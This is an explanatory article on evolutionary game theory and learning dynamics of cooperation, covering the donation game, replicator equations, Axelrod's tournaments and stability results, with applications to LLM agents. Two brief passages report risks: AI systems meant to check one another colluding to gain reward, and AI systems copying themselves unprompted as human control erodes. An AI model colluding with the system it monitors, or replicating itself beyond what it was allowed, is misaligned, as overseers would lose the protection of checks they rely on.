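# Can cooperation grow without bound among evolving and learning agents?

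## What would it mean for cooperation to grow without bound?

In biology and game theory, an agent cooperates when it gives up something to benefit another agent, and defects when it withholds that help. The agent can be an animal, a person, a firm or a computer program. Cooperation is common in nature, from cells in a body to people in villages and states. This long puzzled biologists, because natural selection favours whatever reproduces best and a cooperator gives something away. Computer scientists now face a similar problem with language-model agents, which are programs that use a system such as ChatGPT or Claude to act on someone's behalf. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that these agents already negotiate contracts, allocate computing resources and bid in markets. An agent doing such work can often gain by taking help and giving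 none.

García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, regard the basic mechanisms that make cooperation possible as well understood in principle. How far cooperation can grow is less settled, partly because "more cooperation" can mean several things, only some of which have an upper limit.

### One meeting and many

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later gave it its name and its story, in which the police invite each of two prisoners to betray the other. The simplest version is the donation game. Each of two players decides whether to pay a cost c so that the partner receives a benefit b, where b is larger than c. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, writes the four possible payoffs as b − c, −c, b and 0. With b = 3 and c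 = 1, a player earns:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting brings 3 where cooperating would bring 2. If the partner defects, defecting brings 0 where cooperating would bring −1. Either way the defector saves the cost of 1, and in a single meeting nothing the player does can affect whether the partner's 3 arrives. So defection is the best reply to everything, and two players who both see this earn 0 each when they could have had 2 each. (García and Traulsen use the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. That is the same game with 1 added to every entry, and a bonus that everyone gets regardless changes nobody's best reply.)

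If players may meet again, defecting today can lose them their partner's help tomorrow. Suppose another round follows each one with probability δ, the continuation probability. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), which is ten when δ = 0.9. If the partner cooperates until the first betrayal and never afterwards, steady cooperation earns 2 per round, or an expected total of 2/(1 − δ), while steady defection earns 3 once and then nothing. Cooperation does at least as well as defection when δ is at least 1/3, or in general at least c/b. At δ = 0.9, cooperation earns an expected 20 and defection earns 3. Tit for tat, a milder rule that cooperates first and then repeats the partner's last move, gives the same threshold.

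The open end matters because if both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People don't always act on this reasoning. When the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams played a hundred rounds at RAND, they often cooperated.

Repetition also leaves mutual defection possible, because a player's best response to a partner who always defects is still to defect every time. García and Traulsen show that mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria once δ is large enough, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The payoffs therefore don't determine which outcome a group of agents will reach. That depends on where the agents start and how they change their behaviour.

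### Copying and learning

Agents can change through evolution or learning. In evolutionary dynamics, strategies spread because successful agents leave more offspring or attract more imitators, and no agent has to work anything out. The usual model is the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the population average. In learning dynamics, a single agent tries different actions, receives rewards, and shifts towards the actions that were rewarded. Reinforcement learning is the machine version. Wang, Fu and Chen (2024) draw a similar distinction in *Mathematics of multi-agent learning systems*, between imitating others and adjusting to one's own feedback.

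The mathematics of evolution and learning is similar. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, explain that a population with a mix of types corresponds to a single learner with a mix of actions. For example, a population in which 60% of agents cooperate corresponds to one agent that cooperates 60% of the time, and the replicator equation can describe how either one changes.

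But Barfuss and colleagues point out that copying assumes agents can see each other's strategies and results and agree on what success is, whereas a learner needs only its own reward. When a defector meets a cooperator in the donation game, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1, so an onlooker who copies the winner will copy the defector. A learner instead compares its own actions with one another and may never find out what its partner earned.

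Both descriptions fit AI systems. Developers train a model by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments that improve its score. Developers, customers and regulators then decide which models to use, copy or ban. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares the training to the development of a single organism, and these decisions to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates one case of this selection, in which users choose an assistant and its instructions by imitating whatever has performed well. A model can also adapt during use, without retraining, by responding to what happened earlier in a conversation.

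A single AI agent may be trained, selected and still adapting at the same time. In biology, learning and selection are mostly separate, because an animal's genes don't carry what it learned to its offspring. AI systems could pass on acquired traits directly, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains. Some researchers already combine learning and selection deliberately. In *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, agents learn by reinforcement, and selection then spreads the policies that did best.

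Researchers dispute whether any of this amounts to Darwinian evolution. Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argued that AI agents meet the three classic conditions: they vary, new versions retain features of old ones, and some kinds spread at the expense of others. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguished "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. The philosopher Maarten Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat but thought the three had overstated how close it is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) answered that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, but granted that this is not yet a product of evolution. The study of cooperation can proceed without settling the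 dispute, because its models require only that successful strategies leave more copies, which can happen in either scenario.

### Five things that could grow

The donation game has at least five quantities in it that someone might have in mind when they talk of cooperation growing.

| Quantity | Example | Ceiling by definition |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cooperators | 60 agents in 100 cooperate, later 90 | 1 |
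| Amount invested per act | A player who used to give 1 now gives 5 | None |
| Payoffs at stake | Helping now costs 10 and is worth 30 | None |
| Number of partners or group members | Two players, later two thousand | None |
| Accumulated wealth | Two steady cooperators hold 2 each after one round and 200 after a hundred | None |

The amount an agent invests is easily confused with the payoffs at stake. Agents choose how much to invest, but the stakes are part of the game and can rise without any agent changing its behavior.

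The share of cooperators can't exceed 1, and neither can the probability that a single learner cooperates. For the share, the questions are whether it reaches 1 and whether it stays there. Many models include mutation, the occasional arrival of an agent with a random strategy. Under mutation no population remains at exactly 1 forever, so "staying there" needs a looser meaning. García and Traulsen simulate a population of 20 agents in which each new copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a mutant, and they report the average level of cooperation over the long run.

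The definitions of the remaining quantities set no upper limit, but analysis or experiment is needed to find out whether they have one in practice. Investment might stop rising at the point where the giver would lose more by investing another unit than it would gain in return. Groups might also stop growing, because, as Barfuss and colleagues stress, reciprocity is hard to stabilise among many, mostly anonymous participants.

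A quantity can also rise forever and stay bounded. An investment that goes from 1 to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875, and so on, covering half the remaining distance each time, always increases but never reaches 2. Growth without bound is a stronger claim, because it requires the quantity to eventually pass every level.

Growing wealth is weak evidence of growing cooperation, because wealth can accumulate even when cooperation doesn't increase. If a game never ends, two agents who each earn 2 per round will eventually pass any level of wealth, even if neither becomes more cooperative after the first round. If the game instead continues with probability 0.9 after each round, each agent's expected total is 20.

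Barfuss and colleagues note that complex-systems researchers, who include most evolutionary modellers, typically report the level of cooperation, while researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning typically report total welfare. With fixed payoffs, the two measures rise and fall together. If a share x of agents cooperates and pairs form at random, the average payoff per agent per round is 2x. Once the stakes can change, welfare can be higher even when fewer agents cooperate. A population in which only half the agents cooperate, but where helping costs 10 and is worth 30, averages 10 per agent per round, compared with 2 for universal cooperation at the old stakes.

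### Appearing, spreading, persisting, increasing

Saying that agents "evolved to cooperate" or "learned to cooperate" could mean any of four things. The first is that cooperation appears, meaning that at least one agent starts to cooperate. The second is that it spreads from rarity, meaning that a few cooperators among many defectors do well enough to become more common. The third is that it persists, meaning that a population that already cooperates continues to do so despite newcomers and mistakes. The fourth is that it increases indefinitely, meaning that one of the quantities that have no upper limit eventually exceeds any given level.

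Cooperation can appear without spreading, and it can persist under the same rules and payoffs that stop it from spreading. Suppose 100 agents play the repeated donation game in pairs, with δ = 0.9. One is a reciprocator, who helps until a partner defects, and the other 99 always defect. The reciprocator loses 1 in the first round of each match and earns nothing afterwards, so it does worse than every defector and cooperation does not spread. If a lone defector instead faces 99 reciprocators, it gains 3 from each of them in the first round and nothing afterwards, while the reciprocators expect 20 from each match with one another. Cooperation then persists, at least against that kind of newcomer.

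García and Traulsen argue that starting cooperation is usually harder than stabilising it. They add that knowing a strategy is evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare alternative can invade once everybody uses it, does not explain how a population would come to use it. Even stable cooperation may not last, because a strategy that resists every rival in the model may still be invaded by one that the modeller left out.

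Learning agents show the same gap. Barfuss and colleagues model two learners who share an environment that can collapse. Each defector adds 0.1 to the chance of collapse at every step, and after a collapse each agent loses 5 per step until the environment recovers. They slowly vary the discount factor, the weight the learners put on future reward, which plays much the same role as δ. As it rises, the pair switches from defection to cooperation at about 0.83. When it falls again, they keep cooperating down to about 0.7. Between those values, whether the agents cooperate depends on their history, so a discount factor too low to start cooperation can still be high enough to sustain it.

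The same model gives a reason to distrust short experiments. Two runs with almost identical starting points appeared to settle after about 180 steps and stayed put for over 200 more, then moved to very different outcomes. An observer who stopped at step 300 would have reported that both were stable.

Some recent work on AI distinguishes these claims. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) treats separately the questions of when behaviour that benefits humans emerges under natural selection and when it persists. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* treats it as an open question whether the cooperative tendencies of newer language models persist, deepen or erode under evolutionary pressure. "Deepen" is closest to the claim that cooperation increases indefinitely, which is the hardest claim to get evidence on because any experiment ends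 after finitely many rounds.

### Cooperation with whom?

All of these quantities cover only the players. The donation game leaves out effects on anyone else, so an act can be cooperative by definition and still do harm overall. Suppose each act of help lowers the giver's payoff by 1, raises the partner's by 3 and lowers a bystander's by 2.5. The pair gains 2, but the total for all three falls by 0.5, so the total loss grows as the pair cooperates more. Sellers who collude to keep prices high are cooperating in this sense, at their customers' expense.

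In a 2004 prisoner's dilemma tournament, a team from Southampton University entered 60 programs that could recognise one another from their first five to ten moves. When two of them met, one cooperated throughout and the other defected throughout, which gave the defector the highest score the game allows. They defected against programs from other teams. Southampton's entries took the top three places, while the programs that had cooperated with them finished well down the table.

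Cooperation among AI systems may harm the people in charge of them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that several proposals for keeping AI safe, including some in which one system helps people check another's work, depend on those systems not cooperating with each other. If the checker and the system it checks learned to help each other, each might earn more reward, but the people relying on the check would lose its protection.

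## Do cooperators spread when successful strategies are copied?

If agents meet each partner only once, copying successful strategies eliminates cooperation. If they meet repeatedly, cooperators who reciprocate can take over, but in a very large population they must start with a large enough share. The replicator equation gives the minimum share.

### A single meeting

For any one strategy in a population, the replicator equation is

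dx/dt = x (f − φ)

Here x is the strategy's share of the population and dx/dt is the speed at which that share changes. The term f is the average payoff to an agent using the strategy against the current mix of opponents, and φ is the average payoff across the whole population. Because growth depends on the difference f − φ, a strategy spreads only if it earns more than average, however high its own payoff is. Growth is also proportional to x because a strategy with a hundred users offers ten times as many examples to imitate as one with ten. Nobody can imitate a strategy that has no users, so the equation never introduces new strategies. It also assumes a population large enough for luck to average out, and partners who meet at random.

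Now let a share x of agents cooperate in the donation game, with one meeting per pair. A random partner cooperates with probability x, so every agent receives bx on average, whatever it does itself. Cooperators also pay c. Their payoff is bx − c, the defectors' payoff is bx, and the population average is bx − cx. Cooperators fall short of that average by c(1 − x), which gives

dx/dt = −c x(1 − x)

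The right-hand side is negative for every share of cooperators between 0 and 1, so cooperation declines from any mixed starting point. The benefit b does not appear in the equation because defectors receive as much help as cooperators do. Increasing b therefore does not help cooperators spread.

With c = 1, the share of cooperators in a population falls from 99% to 50% after about 4.6 units of time and to 1% after about 9.2, where the length of a unit depends on how fast agents copy. With b = 3, the average payoff falls from 1.98 to 0.02 over the same period. Agents always copy the strategy with the higher payoff, yet they all end up with lower payoffs. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes unconditional defection as the only evolutionarily stable strategy of the single game.

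### The threshold for tit for tat

Suppose instead that after each round, each pair plays again with probability δ, and that the population contains only tit-for-tat players and unconditional defectors. The expected total payoffs per match are below, with their values for b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9.

| | Against tit for tat | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat earns | (b − c)/(1 − δ) = 20 | −c = −1 |
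| A defector earns | b = 3 | 0 |

A population that plays tit for tat resists a rare defector if (b − c)/(1 − δ) is larger than b. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the earlier threshold, δ above c/b, in the form

δb > c

In words, the help a player can expect in the next round must be worth more than the cost of helping in this one.

A rare tit-for-tat player among defectors does worse than they do at any value of δ, because it gains nothing after the first round. So when δb > c, neither strategy can invade when the other is common, and the two do equally well at some intermediate share of tit-for-tat players.

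To find it, subtract the defectors' average payoff from tit for tat's when a share x of agents plays tit for tat. After some cancelling, tit for tat's advantage is

x (b − c) δ/(1 − δ) − c

The fraction δ/(1 − δ) is the expected number of rounds after the first, which is nine when δ = 0.9. A tit-for-tat player pays c in the first round whoever the partner turns out to be. With probability x the partner is another reciprocator, and then each later round brings b − c. The advantage is zero at

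x* = c(1 − δ) / (δ(b − c))

With the example's numbers the advantage is 18x − 1, and x* is 1/18, or about 5.6%.

The threshold depends heavily on how long relationships last. With b = 3 and c = 1, it is 100% at δ = 1/3, where tit for tat is only just stable, and it falls to 50% at δ = 0.5 and about 0.5% at δ = 0.99. It stays above zero as long as δ is below 1.

Putting the advantage back into the replicator equation gives dx/dt = x(1 − x)(18x − 1), which produces the following speeds.

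| Share playing tit for tat | Tit for tat earns | Defectors earn | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.005 |
| 6% | 0.26 | 0.18 | +0.005 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 0.30 | +0.07 |
| 50% | 9.50 | 1.50 | +2.00 |
| 99% | 19.79 | 2.97 | +0.17 |

A population that starts with 5% cooperators drifts down to 1% in about 3.8 units of time and keeps falling. One that starts with 6% takes 1.9 units to reach 10%, another 0.9 to reach 50%, and another 0.2 to reach 90%. The cooperators' share then grows more slowly. Going from 90% to 99% takes about 0.15 units, as does going from 99% to 99.9%, and every further tenfold cut in the number of defectors takes about as long. For this second population, the graph of the share over time is an S-shaped curve that flattens just below 100%.

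Growth flattens because hardly any defectors are left to convert. Even at a share of 99%, tit for tat earns nearly 17 more per match than defection, a far larger lead than in the middle of the curve, where growth is fastest. The average payoff also levels off, at 20 per match, because full cooperation in a game with fixed payoffs can't earn more.

### How a lone cooperator can get across

Under the replicator equation, a single reciprocator in a very large population has no chance of spreading. But real populations are finite, so a strategy that is doing badly may still get copied a few times by luck.

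The standard model of copying successful strategies is the Moran process, in which the population has a fixed size N. In each step, one agent reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its copy replaces a randomly chosen agent. Without mutation, the process ends only when one strategy reaches fixation, meaning that every agent uses it. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* notes that the Moran process becomes the replicator dynamics as N goes to infinity, so the two models differ only in the role of chance.

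Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Evolutionary Stability in Finite Populations*, used this process to study a single tit-for-tat player among defectors. They set each agent's fitness to 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the intensity of selection. At w = 0 the game doesn't affect fitness, so each of the N agents has a 1/N chance that its descendants eventually take over. Selection therefore favours a newcomer if its chance of taking over is greater than 1/N.

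In a group of 20 agents, one plays tit for tat and the rest defect, with the payoffs above and w = 0.01. Tit-for-tat players earn less than defectors while there are only one or two of them, but more once there are at least three. The strategy therefore needs luck to reach three players, after which selection helps it spread. The formula of Nowak and colleagues gives it about a 7% chance of taking over, compared with the benchmark of 5%.

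Reciprocators could still explain cooperation even if each one fails 93% of the time. If mutation keeps producing new reciprocators, only one has to succeed, and at a 7% success rate that takes about 14 attempts on average.

Nowak and colleagues also found a general condition, called the one-third rule. Under weak selection (w close to zero) in a large population, selection favours tit for tat replacing defection if x* is below one third. With b = 3 and c = 1, this requires δ to exceed 0.6, or an average of more than 2.5 rounds per match. Once established, tit for tat needs a δ of only 1/3 to persist, so cooperation needs longer relationships to spread from a single agent than to survive once it is common.

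The fraction comes from averaging a newcomer's payoff advantage over all the shares of the population it could pass through on the way to fixation. Under weak selection, its chance of fixation depends on this average. Low shares count for more because every newcomer's descendants begin there and most die out there. In a large population, the weight on a share x is proportional to 1 − x, so the weighted mean share is exactly one third. The advantage is linear in x, so its average equals its value at one third. Selection therefore favours tit for tat if it would earn more than defection in a population where a third of the agents already used it.

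In the running example, tit for tat's advantage at that point is 18/3 − 1 = 5. Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, prove a formula that amounts to 1/N + (w/2) × this advantage. For 20 agents and w = 0.01, it gives 7.5%, which is close to the exact figure.

### How much the one-third rule promises

*Universality of weak selection* (2010) reports that the rule extends beyond the Moran process to the Wright–Fisher process, where a whole generation is replaced at once, and to a very broad class of models from population genetics. It also discusses some processes that violate the rule.

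However, Sample and Allen show that combining weak selection with a large population gives different results depending on which assumption comes first. If selection becomes weak much faster than the population becomes large, the one-third rule follows. If the population becomes large much faster, a strategy that earns less than the residents while it is rare does worse than a neutral newcomer. Tit for tat among defectors is such a strategy, so the optimistic result doesn't hold in this case.

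The table shows the effect for the running example, with w kept at 0.01.

| Population size | Neutral chance of takeover | Tit for tat's chance compared with neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 1.4 times |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | About 5 times |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | About the same |
| 20,000 | 0.005% | Less than a tenth |

In a population of 20,000, the threshold of 5.6% is about 1,100 agents. A lone reciprocator's descendants would have to reach that number by chance, with selection working against them. Nowak and colleagues found the same barrier and concluded that intermediate population sizes are best for getting cooperation started. Very small populations are bad for cooperation because helping another agent also helps a competitor. With only two agents, for example, a tit-for-tat player who helps the other is helping its only competitor.

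Stronger selection also makes it harder for cooperators to spread. According to *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014), when selection is strong, a strategy is stable in a finite population under the same condition as in an infinite one, and unconditional defection meets that condition.

Even an arbitrarily large payoff for mutual cooperation does not guarantee that cooperators take over. Nowak and colleagues worked out the limiting case, in which the payoff to two reciprocators who meet grows without bound. In a large population under weak selection, a single reciprocator's chance of taking over then rises only to one half. A lone reciprocator has nobody to cooperate with until someone copies it, so the size of the payoff does not affect its chance of being copied the first time.

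Comparing takeovers in the two directions gives a result that doesn't depend on which assumption is applied first. Sample and Allen find that tit for tat is more likely to replace defection than the reverse if x* is below one half. In the population of 20, a lone defector takes over a tit-for-tat population about 1.9% of the time, while a lone tit-for-tat player takes over a population of defectors about 7% of the time. If mutations are rare and equally common in both directions, such a population spends nearly four fifths of its time playing tit for tat. This calculation allows only two strategies and no mistakes, and both restrictions matter a good deal once cooperation is common.

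### Axelrod's tournaments

Much of the optimism about reciprocity came from competitions between computer programs, more than two decades before the one-third rule. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports a tournament with entries invited mainly from experts in game theory. Each of the 14 programs played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. In each round, both players scored 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other scored 0. Tit for tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points per match. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would have scored 600 each.

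Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect. The eight nice programs took the top eight places, and the lowest of them scored about 70 points more than the best of the others. Tit for tat won even though it can't outscore its opponent in a match, since it defects only after its opponent has.

Axelrod then published the results and held a second tournament, described in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. The 62 entrants could study what had worked in the first, and this time they didn't know how long the matches would last. Tit for tat won again. Axelrod credited its success to being nice, quick to retaliate, ready to forgive and easy for others to understand. He later concluded in *Citation Classic Commentary* (1992) that cooperation based on reciprocity can emerge and prove stable if the "shadow of the future" is long enough.

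The replicator model supports the claim about stability, since δb > c requires a long enough shadow of the future. It gives less support to the claim about emergence, because a longer shadow lowers the share of reciprocators needed for cooperation to spread but doesn't remove that threshold. Axelrod's tournaments were unlikely to reveal this problem. Matches in the second tournament averaged 151 rounds, and at that length, with his payoffs, tit for tat can spread among unconditional defectors once it exceeds about 0.3% of the population. The programs also earned their points against a fixed list of opponents, many of them willing to cooperate, whereas a reciprocator surrounded by defectors has no cooperative partners.

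### How much tit for tat owed to its opponents

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, re-examined the scores from the first tournament. The nice programs all cooperated with one another, so their ranking depended largely on their scores against two programs that weren't nice, which Axelrod had called "kingmakers". Tit for tat scored 597 points against one of these, Downing, while six of the other seven nice programs scored between 158 and 309.

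To see how much this mattered, Rapoport and colleagues split the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent the winner of each group to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible groupings. Tit for tat won 11% of these tournaments, while the entry that had originally come second won 30%. Nice programs as a whole won 99.7%. When only the eight nice programs played, tit for tat tied for last place. Reciprocity in general did well in the re-analysis, though tit for tat did not.

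The second tournament was harder to check because the code that ran it is lost, but the entrants' Fortran programs survive. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got them running and replayed the tournament 25,000 times, since some of the programs make random choices. Tit for tat won about 63% of the replays, and a more elaborate relative of it, submitted by Otto Borufsen, won about 31%. Borufsen's program came third in 1980, but with different random numbers it could easily have won and become famous instead.

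In the replays, programs cooperated in 75% of their moves on average, and the top entries cooperated almost perfectly with one another. Knight and colleagues attribute this to the publicity around the first tournament, which led many entrants to write programs that resembled tit for tat or worked well with it. Tit for tat's second victory was therefore not an independent confirmation of its first.

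Knight and colleagues added every possible combination of one to four programs from a modern library of 209 to the original 63 entries from 1980. Tit for tat still won between 61% and 85% of the resulting tournaments, depending on how many programs were added. When all 209 were added, the best of the 1980 entries, Borufsen's program, came 16th, and tit for tat finished lower. Researchers had used automated training to produce seven of the top eight strategies. These seven cooperated with other strong players and appeared to exploit weak ones.

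That last source of points depends on the tournament format. Weak programs stay in a tournament however badly they do, so a strategy can exploit them until the end. If agents instead copied successful strategies, the exploited strategies would become rarer, and a strategy that relied on them would have to score its points against those that remained.

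## Once cooperation is common, does it last?

Cooperation among reciprocators can last a long time, but in most models it eventually breaks down. While nobody defects, agents who would never retaliate earn the same as agents who would, so they can become common by luck. Defectors then do well against them. How often this happens, and how quickly cooperation returns, depends on mistakes, the mutation rate and the strategies available to the agents.

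### How a tit-for-tat population breaks down

Take the repeated donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, and add agents who cooperate whatever their partner does. The expected payoffs per match are:

| | Against tit for tat | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat earns | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| An unconditional cooperator earns | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| A defector earns | 3 | 30 | 0 |

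The first two rows differ only in the last column, so without defectors, tit for tat and unconditional cooperation earn the same. Selection then favors neither, and their shares change only by chance, which is called neutral drift. The descendants of a single unconditional cooperator among N − 1 tit-for-tat players have a 1/N chance of taking over.

If one defector enters a population in which a share y cooperates unconditionally, it expects 3 + 27y per match, while everyone else gets about 20. The defector does better than the others once y is above 17/27, or 63%. In general, this threshold is 1 − c/(δb), which stays below 1 − c/b (here 67%) however long relationships last.

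Crossing 63% doesn't necessarily end cooperation, because defectors hurt unconditional cooperators far more than they hurt tit for tat. Suppose a few defectors enter a large population of 90% unconditional cooperators and 10% tit for tat. Under the replicator equation, the defectors grow to about 80% of the population, run out of unconditional cooperators to exploit and then die out, leaving almost only tit for tat. If tit for tat starts at 5% instead, the defectors take over permanently. To outlast the defectors, tit for tat must start above 1/18 of the population, the same share it needs to spread among defectors. Cooperation is less safe in small populations, where chance can wipe out the last few tit for tat players.

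### No strategy is safe

Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no pure strategy (one that never chooses at random) is evolutionarily stable in the iterated prisoner's dilemma if δ is high enough and several kinds of mutant can be present together.

Their argument uses the fact that two strategies can play identically with each other and still differ in how they would react to a move that neither makes. A third strategy can make that move and reward one reaction more than the other. For example, tit for tat always cooperates with tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. The third strategy is suspicious tit for tat, which defects first and then copies its partner. Tit for tat and suspicious tit for tat take turns defecting against each other, which gives tit for tat an expected payoff of 8.9. Tit for two tats ignores the opening defection and keeps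 cooperating, for an expected payoff of 17. If mutation keeps supplying a few suspicious players, tit for two tats spreads and tit for tat declines.

In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) describe a related route that needs only one mutant at a time. In an indirect invasion, a neutral mutant spreads by drift and allows another strategy to invade that could not have done so alone. For example, unconditional cooperators can drift into a population playing tit for tat, and defectors can then invade. Building on their 2016 theorem, they explain that every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, meaning every strategy that is a best reply to itself, can be invaded this way. The theorem covers all deterministic strategies, including ones with unlimited memory, so they expect smarter agents to go through the same cycles.

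Defection can also give way to cooperation. Suspicious tit for tat never cooperates first, so among defectors it earns the same as they do and can spread by chance. A strategy that cooperates twice before it starts copying its partner can then get a suspicious player to cooperate. In the running example, this strategy spreads once suspicious players exceed about 10% of the population.

García and van Veelen simulated this with strategies that could grow to any length. They added 1 to each payoff in the running example, set δ to 0.75, and gave each newcomer a one-in-ten-thousand chance of mutating. Populations of 512 and 1,024 agents moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. In their 2016 results, indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the exits from equilibria in populations above 500, and up to 100% at 1,000.

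These results do not show how much of the time a population cooperates. If cooperation collapses once in a million generations and recovers in ten generations, the population is unstable in the theorem's sense but still cooperates almost all the time.

### How much of the cycle is cooperative

*Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) studies finite populations with mutation and three strategies: unconditional defection, tit for tat and unconditional cooperation. Tit for tat's payoff is reduced slightly because the strategy is more complex. Unconditional cooperators therefore do slightly better than tit for tat players, and selection as well as chance moves the population towards unconditional cooperation. With this reduction, defection is the only strict equilibrium, meaning the only strategy from which any switch makes a player worse off. The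 population nevertheless cycles from defection to tit for tat to unconditional cooperation and back, and for some parameters it spends almost all its time at tit for tat, whereas standard theory for very large populations would predict that defection wins.

With selection intensity w = 0.01 and no complexity cost, the population of 20 from the previous section spent about 21% of its time in defection when mutations were rare and only tit for tat and defection were available. With unconditional cooperation as a third option, it spends about 34% in defection, 48% in tit for tat and 18% in unconditional cooperation. Defection becomes more common because defectors can now also take over from unconditional cooperators. A lone defector has an 11% chance of taking over a population of unconditional cooperators, compared with 1.9% for a tit-for-tat population.

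Larger populations cooperate less if mutations stay very rare. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, proved that a large population with these three types (with a forgiving version of tit for tat) then spends virtually all its time in defection. Population size has little effect on how quickly cooperation gives way to defection, because each neutral mutant is less likely to take over a large population, but a large population also produces more of them. Returning to cooperation gets much harder, because the threshold that a lone reciprocator's descendants must reach grows with the population.

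### Which strategies the modeller lets in

The jump from 21% to 34% came from adding one strategy, so any claim about how long cooperation lasts depends on which strategies the model includes. This is García and Traulsen's main criticism of the field. Two of the three strategies in Imhof and colleagues' model are cooperative, so the model favours cooperation before selection begins. A less biased list would include every strategy of the same complexity, which means all eight that choose a first move and then react to the partner's last move. García and Traulsen found somewhat less cooperation with all eight than with the usual three. Strategies that a modeller would probably leave out, such as cooperating once and then always defecting, sometimes became as common as unconditional defection.

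*Complete Spaces* makes the idea precise by defining a set of strategies as "payoff-complete" if, against any opponent in the set, any outside strategy can be replaced by a member without changing either player's payoff. The usual set of three strategies fails this test. Against tit for tat, those three produce either full cooperation or one successful defection followed by mutual defection, but never the alternating punishment that suspicious tit for tat sets off.

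The list of available strategies can matter much more in other games. García and Traulsen discuss a model in which agents may contribute to a common pot, contribute and also punish those who don't, defect, or stay out for a modest guaranteed payoff. With these four strategies, punishers become the most common type and cooperation is high. If anyone can punish anyone, there are 24 strategies and cooperation collapses. If agents who stay out can neither punish nor be punished, nine strategies remain and cooperation returns. García and Traulsen want modellers to justify their choice of strategies by describing who could actually observe and punish whom.

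Neutral drift also appears in their reputation example. When a fixed norm determines who has a good reputation, agents who choose only how to treat good and bad partners can sustain cooperation. When agents can also choose among 16 norms, the number of strategies grows from 4 to 64 and cooperation collapses. Agents who behave alike but hold different norms earn the same payoff, so the norms drift.

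### Mistakes and forgiveness

The cases so far have involved no mistakes. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each then gets an average payoff of 1 per round instead of 2. A second mistake can restore cooperation, but it can also lead to mutual defection.

To see where this leads, let p be the chance that a player cooperates after the partner cooperated, and q the chance after the partner defected. If two such players cooperate a share s of the time in the long run, then s = ps + q(1 − s), which gives

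s = q/(1 − p + q)

Tit for tat with an error rate of ε has p = 1 − ε and q = ε, so s is one half. Rarer mistakes delay the decline in cooperation, but it still falls to the same level. With mistakes, unconditional cooperators do better than tit for tat in a tit-for-tat population, because they immediately end any cycle of retaliation. Selection therefore pushes the population towards leniency, whereas without mistakes only drift did.

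Generous tit for tat repairs this by sometimes cooperating after a defection. If it forgives a third of the time and makes mistakes in 1% of moves, two such players cooperate about 97% of the time. Forgiveness has a limit, though. A steady defector gets help in a share q of rounds and earns bq, while a cooperator earns b − c. Defection doesn't pay if

q ≤ 1 − c/b

which is two thirds in the example. Generous tit for tat can still drift. As Tkadlec and colleagues point out, players who always return cooperation earn the same with one another at every level of forgiveness if nobody makes mistakes. The average q can wander past the limit, and defectors then invade.

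Win-stay lose-shift also prevents the drift. It repeats its last move if the partner cooperated and switches if the partner defected. When two players use this strategy and one defects by accident, that player defects again in the next round while the other switches to defection. Both then switch back to cooperation. If a win-stay lose-shift player accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator, the partner keeps cooperating, so the player keeps defecting until the next mistake. Unconditional cooperators therefore earn less than the win-stay lose-shift residents and can't spread by drift.

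Its weakness is that it cooperates every other round against a steady defector, who therefore earns b/2 per round. Residents earn b − c per round with each other, so the defector does worse than they do only if b is more than twice c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the defector earns 1.5 and the residents 2, so cooperation holds. With b = 1.5 and the same c, the defector would earn 0.75 and the residents 0.5.

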